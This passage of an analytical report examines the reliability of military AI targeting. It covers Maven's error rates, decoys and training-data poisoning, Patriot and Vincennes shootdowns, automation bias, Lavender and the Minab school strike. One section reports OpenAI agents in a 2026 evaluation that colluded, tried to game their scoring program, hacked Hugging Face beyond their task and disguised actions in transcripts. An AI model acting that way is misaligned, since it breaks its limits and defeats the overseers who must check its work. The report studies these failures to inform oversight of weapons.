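Government Executive reported the first figures later in the same month as the trial. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) takes the Somali figure from Manson's book. The Philippine and Ukrainian figures also come from that book, so three of the five rows depend on Manson's reporting. The 2024 figures appear second-hand on a page by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University.

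Maven's figures of 80% in 2017 and 60% in 2024 are not evidence that it got worse, because the 80% covered several kinds of object in one place, after a week of adjustments there, while the 60% was for tanks. The Middle Eastern and Somali figures don't necessarily conflict either. A model can identify most objects correctly and still produce mostly false alarms, as with the 10,000 vehicles. Neither percentage is much use unless we know whether it is a share of the objects in the video or of the boxes on the screen.

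Maven's first task also left unusual room for error. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem where lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. An analyst can ignore a wrong box. In Somalia, the boxes flickered on and off because the software judged each image separately, and operators stopped using it.

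Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thinner. In the summer of 2025, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a video demonstration in which Maven's algorithms identified Chinese destroyers. Manson told Bateman that the algorithms could do this only sometimes, and that target recognition had not worked on the drones meant to use it. The obstacles included sea spray on the lens, which could make the software lose a ship, and the difficulty of installing the algorithms on drones from several makers.

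A demonstration of this kind gives no error rate. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) says that the Pentagon often hides from Congress and the public even basic information about how effective and safe its systems are. Software in late 2026 may be much better than the older percentages suggest. To show that, the Pentagon would have to publish how often the software raises false alarms and misses targets in specified terrain and weather, including in places absent from the training data.

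### Deceiving the sensors

An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Armies used inflatable tanks to mislead observers in the Second World War, and a decoy that looks real on camera may also mislead a model. A weapon that homes on radar signals can follow a false signal. Decoys are lawful, and one that draws a missile to an empty field harms nobody, but one beside a farmhouse endangers the family inside.

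Other tricks exploit the difference between human and machine vision. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites experiments in which researchers put pieces of tape on a stop sign and an image-recognition system classified it, with high confidence, as a speed limit sign. The group argues that weapons need human oversight because people can recognise such attacks when algorithms cannot. That is plausible for the stop sign, which a driver would still read correctly, but less so for an inflatable tank, which is designed to fool people.

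Disguise puts civilians at greater risk than decoys do. If the enemy moves ammunition in ordinary delivery vans, the model misses them, and its users may respond by lowering the threshold or adding delivery vans to the list of targets. In the earlier table, lowering the threshold from high to medium raises the number of civilian vehicles flagged from 10 to 99. The laws of war forbid fighters to kill or wound an enemy while pretending to be civilians, partly because the pretence endangers real civilians.

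In data poisoning, someone tampers with the training pictures or their labels before the weapon leaves the factory, so that the model learns, for example, to treat one type of civilian vehicle as military. The model works normally on everything else. If engineers test it with pictures from the same corrupted collection, it will pass, because the answers they check against contain the same error. Pictures that another team collected and labelled separately could expose the fault, provided they include that type of vehicle. Poisoning is also a common-mode failure, meaning that every weapon using the model has the same fault.

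### A person's legal status

During an American raid in Somalia, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The detection did not establish whether the person was a fighter waiting in ambush or a villager hiding from the gunfire, and the law treats the two very differently.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A model could learn to recognise raised hands or a white cloth, but it would need many examples filmed from above, in poor light and from odd angles, and footage of surrenders is rare compared with footage of soldiers walking, digging or sleeping. A surrendering soldier may also have only one arm free. A one-way drone that detects his gesture in the last second before impact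 also needs some way to turn aside.

The same treaty protects a fighter whose wounds leave him unable to defend himself, but he is even harder to recognize because he may make no gesture at all. From the air, an unconscious man beside his rifle can look like a man waiting in ambush. Watching him for several minutes might settle the matter, but a drone low on battery may not be able to wait that long.

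Civilians who carry weapons may also be mistaken for targets. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A shepherd may carry a rifle against wolves, a policeman carries a pistol, and military medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Software may correctly label a rifle with a score of 0.99 but have no information about what its owner is doing. Under the treaty, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but a model whose only relevant label is "armed man" cannot record that doubt.

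Developers could try to train a model on legal status itself, but they would first need thousands of reliably labelled examples. These are much harder to get than labelled examples of tanks, which someone can inspect up close, because nobody can establish afterwards whether a dead man had meant to surrender.

Using face recognition to find people on a list of known fighters adds two ways to fail, since the match may be wrong and so may the list. Clearview AI, an American company, has offered Ukraine a system that draws on what it says are 10 billion face images, but Wood and colleagues call its reliability unclear. Toh and Ayoub report that face-recognition errors in Gaza contributed to the wrongful arrest and interrogation of Palestinians. Soldiers can release someone they arrested by mistake, but an autonomous weapon's mistake may be fatal. Even a correct match to a real fighter does not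 show whether he is wounded or surrendering.

### Ships, radars and tanks

Recognising an object comes closest to establishing that it is a lawful target when civilians don't own anything that looks like it. Very few civilians drive tanks, so if a model correctly recognises a working tank, the object is almost certainly military. The system still has to determine whose tank it is. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet designs and have captured each other's vehicles, so shape alone is a poor guide to the owner. Armies can put beacons on their own vehicles and soldiers. A signal from a beacon is good evidence that the target is friendly, but the lack of one may only mean that the battery is flat or the enemy is jamming the signal.

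A weapon like the Harpy can recognise a radar by its signals, but it could mistake a civilian radar for a military one, or hit a military radar where the explosion would kill civilians.

The background is simpler at sea, and there are fewer civilians. Manson told Bateman that American planners imagine declaring a section of sea a war zone, giving commercial ships time to leave and treating whatever remains as hostile. They would then accept algorithms that can detect a ship without identifying it. The formula for rare targets supports part of this argument. If half the ships in the zone are hostile, the model whose alarms were wrong 84% of the time on land would be right 95% of the time. If many fishing boats stay and only one ship in ten is hostile, the figure drops to 68%. A fishing crew does not become a lawful target by failing to leave, and such algorithms also do little to protect American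 ships in the same waters. In the interview with Hendrix, Manson relayed another argument for fighting this way at sea, that a missed shot hits water, whereas in a city it hits civilians. This is true when a weapon misses its target, but it does not help people on a ship that the software has wrongly chosen.

People are the hardest targets to identify correctly because a fighter and a civilian have the same outline, may wear similar clothes and can change status within a minute. In a city they also stand close together, and fighters may be a tiny share of the people in view.

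### Would a tired soldier do better?

Supporters of these systems reply that people also misidentify targets. Software does not get frightened or lose concentration in the tenth hour of watching a screen. *Point, click, destroy* describes the best evidence for this. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When Maven's developers ran the same video through their software, it detected him in less than a second.

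In that strike, 39 seconds might have decided whether the shepherd lived. But this is a single case, and people remembered it because the analyst had been slow. The story doesn't include a count of how many rocks and bushes the software would have marked as people at the same setting, and any detector can look quick if its threshold is very low. The software also only detected a man, and the analyst judged that he was a shepherd.

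Kraus quotes a Maven team member who witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 and later said that "[a]n algorithm would never have taken that shot". He also said that the machine could not be worse than a human, but it certainly could in Maven's early years, when algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses and trees as people. Another member blamed delays to the project for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, which Maven had not assisted. Better detection might have alerted the crew to people near the car. But the Americans had followed the car for hours and mistaken its driver, an aid worker, for a militant, and labelling him "man" and his vehicle "car" would not have corrected that mistake.

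A fair test would give the same footage and time limit to software and to soldiers at the end of a long shift, and count the civilians each group missed as well as those each wrongly chose to attack. Until someone publishes such a test, the evidence supports a narrower use, in which software watches for civilians and interrupts strikes that people have already approved. A false alarm then usually just delays the strike, so the crew can set a very low threshold, which caught 99 vehicles in 100 in the earlier example. The same setting would have flagged 1,980 civilian vehicles as targets if it had been used to authorise attacks.

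## Losing command of the weapon

A drone can identify a howitzer correctly and still carry out an attack its commander no longer wants. Suppose the brigade launches the drone at eleven o'clock, a ceasefire begins at noon, and the drone finds and destroys the howitzer at half past twelve. The camera and the model have worked as designed. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, counts harm at an unintended time or place as an accident, just like harm to the wrong people.

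Scharre calls losing command of a weapon a loss of effective control. An operator keeps effective control by predicting how the weapon will behave in a given place and correcting its behavior when the prediction is wrong. Four problems can prevent this, and a radio link helps more with some than with others.

| Cause | Example | Would a working radio link help? |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A part breaks and the weapon turns towards its own side | Only if someone can react before it fires |
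| Broken communications | The drone never receives the order to return | Yes |
| Hostile takeover | The enemy sends the drone its own orders | Perhaps, but the enemy may have got in through it |
| Software exceeding its authorised scope | A planning program sends the drone outside the permitted area | Yes, if someone notices in time and the program cannot block the recall |

### The gun at Lohatla

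On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured fifteen during a training exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) raised the possibility of a software glitch.

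The defence minister described a much shorter burst in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). He said eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second, hitting soldiers at the other guns.

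Reports differ on how long the burst lasted. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives one-eighth of a second, which is surely wrong because a single barrel would have had to fire at least 7,200 rounds a minute. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. Even two seconds would have left a supervisor almost no time to react.

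A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun, as Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota*. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The minister said a pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

The board and the police ruled out software and negligence. Richard Young, a defence IT specialist, disagreed, telling Engelbrecht that end-stops, which would have kept the gun within its permitted arc, were apparently not in place. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, the opposition politician Pieter Groenewald raised a similar question about fixed pins that limit where the gun can fire, and complained that the government had still not published the full report. A mechanical failure remains the best explanation for the gun turning,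 but it does not explain why no other safeguard stopped it.

The accident is poor evidence about software that selects targets, because no such software was in use. According to the minister, the crews had set the guns to manual mode, in which they aim the gun and clamp the barrel in place. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrel within preset limits. Those limits might have saved the soldiers, though the broken connection could have made the limits fail too.

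Lohatla is better evidence of how quickly a weapon can do harm and how a defect can go unnoticed across a fleet. Two days earlier, in the same exercise, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of its eight guns without an accident. After the deaths, the army stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. Inspectors could then look inside each gun for a sheared pin. If the defect had been in shared software, all 48 guns would have had it, and nobody could have found it by inspecting the parts.

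Newer weapons have far more software that could contain such a defect. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, falling to between 0.1 and 0.5 after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which even at the lower rates implies 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Those rates come from a book published in 2004. Most errors would never cause an accident, but a single error in the code that handles a recall could leave a weapon attacking after its commander has ordered it to stop.

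### Out of contact

The South African army could stop using its guns because it could get the order to every crew, but a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive such an order.

A semi-autonomous drone that loses its link before an operator has approved a target cannot attack. A supervised autonomous drone can keep attacking after its supervisor has lost the power to stop it, which makes it fully autonomous even though nobody decided that it should be. Designers can make it fly home or stop attacking when it loses the link, but if they don't, an enemy can end the supervision by jamming the link.

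The longer a drone flies out of contact, the more likely its orders no longer match what the commander wants. Friendly infantry may have captured the howitzer it was sent to destroy, or a family may have taken shelter beside it. If such changes happen at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance of at least one during a flight of t hours is 1 − e^(−t/10). That is about 0.7% for a missile that flies for four and a half minutes, like the HARM, and 59% for a weapon that circles for nine hours.

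The operators also lose track of the weapon. When a drone stops transmitting, they may not know whether it has crashed or is still searching. If it flies at 100 km/h, after half an hour it could be anywhere within 50 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. After an hour the area is four times as large. The commander may have to keep friendly troops out of much of it until the drone is certain to have run out of fuel. Scharre compares a weapon that no longer obeys commands to a mad guard dog. He credits John Borrie of UNIDIR with the point that such a weapon could in effect mine a wide area by accident, disrupting an operation even if it never attacked anything.

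### Hostile takeover

An enemy who takes over a drone can choose which vehicles it attacks without having to deceive its camera. The drone may still recognise every vehicle correctly. Scharre gives a civilian example from 2015, when two hackers revealed software flaws that let them remotely control the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. Armed forces usually protect their radio links better than carmakers did then, but they also face more capable attackers.

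An enemy that finds one flaw in a drone may be able to use it to take over every identical drone within reach, whereas capturing howitzers means defeating each crew. The army can give each drone its own secret key for checking orders, so that stealing one key exposes only one drone. Separate keys do not help if the flaw is in the software that checks them, or if the enemy gains control of the station that sends orders to the whole fleet.

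A takeover is therefore a common-mode failure that the enemy can time. An accidental fault might first appear during an exercise, when the drones carry no explosives, but an enemy who finds a flaw can keep it secret until hundreds of armed drones are in the air above the troops they are meant to support.

Removing a drone's radio receiver prevents the enemy from sending it orders in flight, but it also prevents the commander from recalling it. The enemy can still interfere with the drone in other ways. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a weapon failure, which UNIDIR quotes, includes enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain. If someone tampers with the software before launch, the drone will carry out the altered instructions and nobody will be able to call it back.

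Whether to keep the link depends on which danger is greater. Let r be the chance that an operation develops a fault for which a recall would help, S the number of wrong strikes the recall would prevent, and a the chance that the recall gets through. Let q be the chance that the enemy takes over the fleet by radio, and T the number of wrong strikes that would follow. Keeping the link reduces the expected number of wrong strikes if

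a × r × S > q × T

Suppose each operation has a 2% chance of a fault in which a recall would prevent 100 wrong strikes, and a 0.1% chance of an enemy takeover through the link that would cause 500. If the recall always gets through, the link prevents an average of 2 wrong strikes per operation and causes 0.5, so the commander should keep it. If jamming blocks four recalls in five, the link prevents only 0.4, which is fewer than it causes, and it is no longer worth having. In practice the commander would have only a rough idea of the chance of a takeover, because it depends on which flaws the enemy has found and kept secret.

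One compromise is a receiver that accepts only an order to stop. An enemy who learned to imitate that order could ground the fleet but not redirect it, unless a flaw in the receiver gave access to the rest of the software. The fleet's owner could still lose a battle if the fleet were grounded, and jamming would still block the commander's own order to stop.

### Software that goes beyond its orders

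A weapon can also exceed its commander's limits without a malfunction or enemy interference. The Harpy can hardly do this, because it only searches for signals that match its criteria. An AI agent, a program that chooses its own series of actions to complete a task, has more room to depart from its instructions.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside researchers published their findings in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the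 attack. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises and told them to use only one specified weakness in each target. Many of the exercises were impossible to complete that way, and agents began looking for ways to trick the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

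None of these agents controlled a weapon. The finding could apply to military planning or fire control only if an armed force gave an agent a goal and let it choose the steps. Suppose a brigade tells a planning agent to silence the enemy's artillery by dawn, striking only targets inside a marked sector. If the last three howitzers are just outside the sector, the agent cannot reach the goal without breaking the restriction, much like an agent given an impossible exercise.

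The agent would also need a way around the restriction. An agent that can only write proposals for an officer cannot attack the three howitzers itself, but if it can edit the sector's boundary in the brigade's database, the officer may approve a strike that wrongly appears to fall inside the sector. An agent in fire control would have to be able to release the weapon, with no separate lock beyond its reach. A brigade could not rely on a design document showing that the agent had no access to the boundary, because OpenAI had also intended its agents to be isolated.

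A military agent would need a similar tendency to break its instructions, and the evidence for this is limited. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its hacking filters switched off for the test. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. OpenAI had assigned the agents hacking exercises, so breaking into a company's servers was close to their assigned work. The incident is therefore weak evidence about an agent that schedules supply convoys, but it is more relevant to one that plans strikes, because an unauthorised strike would be just as close to that agent's assigned work.

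Planning agents that work together would also have to distinguish a commander's order from another agent's request. METR notes that the agents at OpenAI may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Of the 533 agents that had been active on their shared message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. If a brigade ran many copies of one planning agent, and one copy started to ignore the sector boundary and asked the others for help, they could quickly join in too.

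Officers might not catch this by reading the agents' records. In the OpenAI incident, at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised, although all the cases METR found were small tests. METR's investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes, and could not rule out that they had missed more extensive tampering. A brigade would therefore need to keep its record of the agent's actions, the sector boundary and the weapon's lock on a system that the agent cannot alter.

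## Human supervisors who do not catch the error

If software cannot open a weapon's lock, a person has to decide when to open it. Scharre calls someone who must authorise each attack a natural fail-safe, because that person can halt a failing weapon before it does more damage. But in the first Patriot shootdown of 2003, the crew authorised a launch that could not have gone ahead without their approval.

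Suppose a drone misidentifies a combine harvester as a howitzer and sends a brigade officer a request to approve an attack on it. The officer needs five things to prevent the attack.

| What the officer needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Independent information | The screen shows a symbol marked "howitzer" and no picture of the harvester |
| Time | The picture arrives, but the officer has four seconds to look at it |
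| Understanding of the system | The officer doesn't know that the model confuses harvesters with howitzers, and sees no reason to look closely |
| Authority to refuse | The officer has doubts, but standing orders say to approve anything that scores above 0.9 |
| A working means of stopping the weapon | The officer orders the drone to abort, and jamming blocks the signal |

A gap in any row lets the attack go ahead. If each of the five is in place 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are in place only 59% of the time (0.9^5), and the officer would miss about two wrongful attacks in five. If orders forbid refusal, the officer will stop none of them, however good the picture is.

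Time matters most with a supervised autonomous weapon, which fires unless someone stops it. An officer who needs 20 seconds to study the picture and 5 to react cannot stop a weapon that fires 15 seconds after showing its target. The same officer would have time to prevent the strike if the weapon needed approval to fire.

Supervisors can easily fail to notice that they no longer have independent information. A symbol, a speed and a position on a map can look like three pieces of evidence when all three come from one radar track.

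### The Tornado

In 2003 the Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no air-defence role but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars. According to MIT Technology Review, operators saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. The system also exchanged coded signals, known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"), with friendly aircraft.

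The Register (2004) reported that a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. According to the British defence ministry's accident summary, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the descending aircraft. The computer matched the flight path to its very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles and displayed the Tornado as a missile heading for the battery. The system sent an IFF query and got no answer, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and launched, killing both airmen. The summary adds that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

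The missing IFF reply was weak evidence for the icon, although it seemed to confirm it. The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV, the military's encrypted form of IFF, had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board also counted some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If only one in fifty of those flights failed to answer, 80 friendly flights would give no reply for each enemy missile.

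The crew also had little other information. The ministry described them as inexperienced and "lacking crucial equipment which could have helped them identify the Tornado". Their battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board wrote more generally that a Patriot battery could be largely alone on the battlefield, sometimes with only a weak connection to its battalion headquarters.

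### The F/A-18

On 2 April two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), nobody had decided to fire when the missiles launched. The unit's screens showed a ballistic missile heading towards it, and a commander ordered the launchers from standby to "ready" so that the crew could fire if necessary. The system was in automatic-fire mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

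The commander had the authority to refuse and could have stopped the launch by leaving the launchers on standby. But the commander did not understand that, in that mode, the order to go to "ready" would remove the choice it was meant to keep open.

Accounts differ on what the radar detected. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, that the system misclassified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile. Scharre writes that the system registered a false track, possibly caused by interference, and that the missiles then homed in on a real aircraft nearby.

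The Defense Science Board's public summary confirms that, in the two shootdowns, the system classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. It says the operating protocol was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But it does not say who approved either launch or which mode each battery was in, and it warns that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes. The evidence for the order to bring the launchers to ready is therefore Scharre's account.

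### Two mistakes in eleven

American Patriot units engaged eleven targets during the main fighting, and two of them were friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18%. Hawley counts the other nine as successful engagements of ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board also counts nine missiles but calls one of the interceptions only a probable success. It also lists a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired at a Patriot battery.

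These two mistakes occurred over 41,000 coalition sorties, or one wrongful engagement for every 20,500 flights. Because there were only nine missiles to find, even that low rate made almost one launch in five a mistake. The computer's own error rate was probably higher, since it may have misclassified other aircraft that crews then spared.

Crews had no good way of knowing this. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and operators' training never included the warning. The Army drilled crews in routines and tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing which said that control officers had spent twelve years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills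 they needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had taught them.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, and training with confusing scenarios and surprises. It also acknowledged that defending against a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic design. None of the nine Iraqi missiles did any damage. Requiring approval for every launch would reduce that protection somewhat in a large salvo, but would have reduced it little when there were thousands of friendly flights for each missile.

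### USS Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, an American crew had killed far more people by misreading largely correct data. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar tracking to missile control, correctly followed the airliner as it climbed. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain fired two missiles at what he took for an attacking F-14 fighter. All 290 people on board the airliner died.

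The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the ship's recordings. An operator had picked up a military IFF code and attributed it to the airliner, which was sending a civilian one. The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Another crew member looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it. Several then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while the recordings showed it climbing through about 12,000 feet. Fogarty's team blamed stress and the crew's tendency to fit new information to the attack they expected. O'Connor (2026) similarly recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

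The display made the mistake easier to make because it gave altitude as a number. An operator had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and an arrow showing the direction might have saved the airliner.

Telling crews to distrust their machines would therefore have been good advice for the battery in Kuwait but bad advice for the crew of the *Vincennes*. Both crews needed a quick way to check what they believed against independent evidence, which on the *Vincennes* was already in the ship's computer.

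### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that it can persist even when other information contradicts the machine. Some researchers have found the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice, particularly when the stakes are high.

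*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and some could change their answer after getting a suggestion from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

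If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to a targeting system could leave them more trusting than no introduction. The study doesn't establish this, because it compared people who already differed in what they knew about AI and may have differed in other ways. Its participants were also members of the public, with no lives at stake. The levelling off doesn't mean that experts are immune, since Kahn and colleagues warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

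*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes two experiments that came closer to a targeting decision. The 558 participants across both experiments briefly saw aerial pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then decided from memory whether a simulated drone should fire. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision 58% of the time in the smaller experiment and 67% in the larger one. Their first answers had been right about 70% of the time, so following the random advice made their decisions less accurate.

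Someone who is 70% sure of a judgment should usually change it when an adviser disagrees, if they have good reason to think the adviser is right 80% of the time. The participants went wrong by believing that the robot's advice was informative, much as the Patriot crews believed that their system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

Accurate independent information doesn't help a supervisor who stops looking at it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students watched gauges in a flight simulator. Those without an automated aid responded to six events 97% of the time, while those whose aid failed to announce the same events responded 59% of the time. When the aid wrongly prompted them to act, they did so about 65% of the time, although accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

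Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further and argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people over-rely on it, calling it a myth that they come from the technology itself. The experiments support the claim about over-reliance. But over-reliance does harm only when the machine is wrong, and the Tornado's crew would have survived if either the computer or the people watching it had done better.

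### Lavender

In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine how the army had used Lavender, software that reportedly marked suspected militants in Gaza. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no female fighters. The officers also said the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases, a figure from a manual check of several hundred names.

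If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that the target was male would catch very few of these errors, since the typical error was flagging a man who had a militant's name or a phone that had once belonged to one. According to these reports, the officers had the authority and means to stop the strike, but hardly any time and almost no independent information.

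The Israeli military denies this account. It calls Lavender a database and says that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. A written verification rule would not contradict the officers' account, because they described what people did under pressure. Still, the review times and the error rate come from anonymous insiders, and nobody outside the military has audited them.

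The army could have spent longer reviewing each name. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes a name, the army would have needed 26 officers working eight-hour shifts for a month. If they had caught eight in ten of the wrong names and mistakenly rejected one in twenty of the correct ones, the share of errors among the remaining names would have fallen from 10% to about 2%. That would depend on the officers having other evidence to consult during the ten minutes. A legal minimum decision time, for example, would not provide that evidence.

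### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. People had approved the target before launch. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

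O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. In October, The Straits Times had reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that the Pentagon intended to delay them until after the elections at the earliest, although a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The fullest account comes from unnamed officials involved in the investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg.

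The error began in a database, where American intelligence had listed the site years earlier as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the neighbouring base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the analyst recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders.

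In February 2026 the administration wanted an overwhelming first day, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven had begun as a tool for detecting objects in drone video and had grown into a system for planning whole operations. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of that work in minutes. The school was entered into Maven with its old military label and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

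Several checks might have caught the error. Central Command, which carried out the attack, had a ten-person civilian-harm team, but cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced it to one person, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Commanders can also order a check of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether they did. The officials said some personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for finding flaws in the intelligence and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

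No public evidence establishes that AI caused the strike. The officials list over-reliance on AI among the causes, but the Pentagon has not published that finding. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to hit. The false label was older than the war and could have misled a planner using paper maps.

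AI may have contributed speed and a false belief that the software was checking the data. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. An officer with ten more minutes and the same database would still have seen the site listed as a naval facility, but the 2018 satellite image would have shown the football pitch.

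In September, United Nations investigators found that American forces had not taken every practicable step to check what the building was, and said that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. Their legal conclusion does not depend on the role of AI, and their report is not binding.

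After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people may have missed. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. How much it helps will depend on whether it can read notes like the one from 2019, and on whether officers keep checking the targets it does not flag.

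## Unintended escalation between armed forces

The missiles that hit the school in Minab were part of a war that governments had already chosen to fight. An autonomous weapon could also open fire before its government has decided to fight, even if its software recognises targets perfectly. A warship is a lawful target in wartime, but a weapon that correctly identifies one and fires on it in peacetime may start a war.

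Strategists distinguish accidental escalation, which begins with an event nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts on purpose but doesn't expect the other to treat the act as a step towards war. A single crisis can involve both.

### A shot in a disputed strait

Suppose two countries, Blue and Red, claim the same strait, and Blue patrols it with armed uncrewed boats. Red often jams radio signals there, so Blue's navy lets the boats defend themselves without human approval. A boat may fire on any warship that comes within five kilometres and points its fire-control radar, which guides weapons, at the boat. One night a Red missile boat approaches a Blue boat to take photographs, and its captain points this radar at the Blue boat as a warning. The Blue boat correctly classifies the Red vessel as a warship, detects that both conditions are met and launches a missile,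 which kills eleven sailors.

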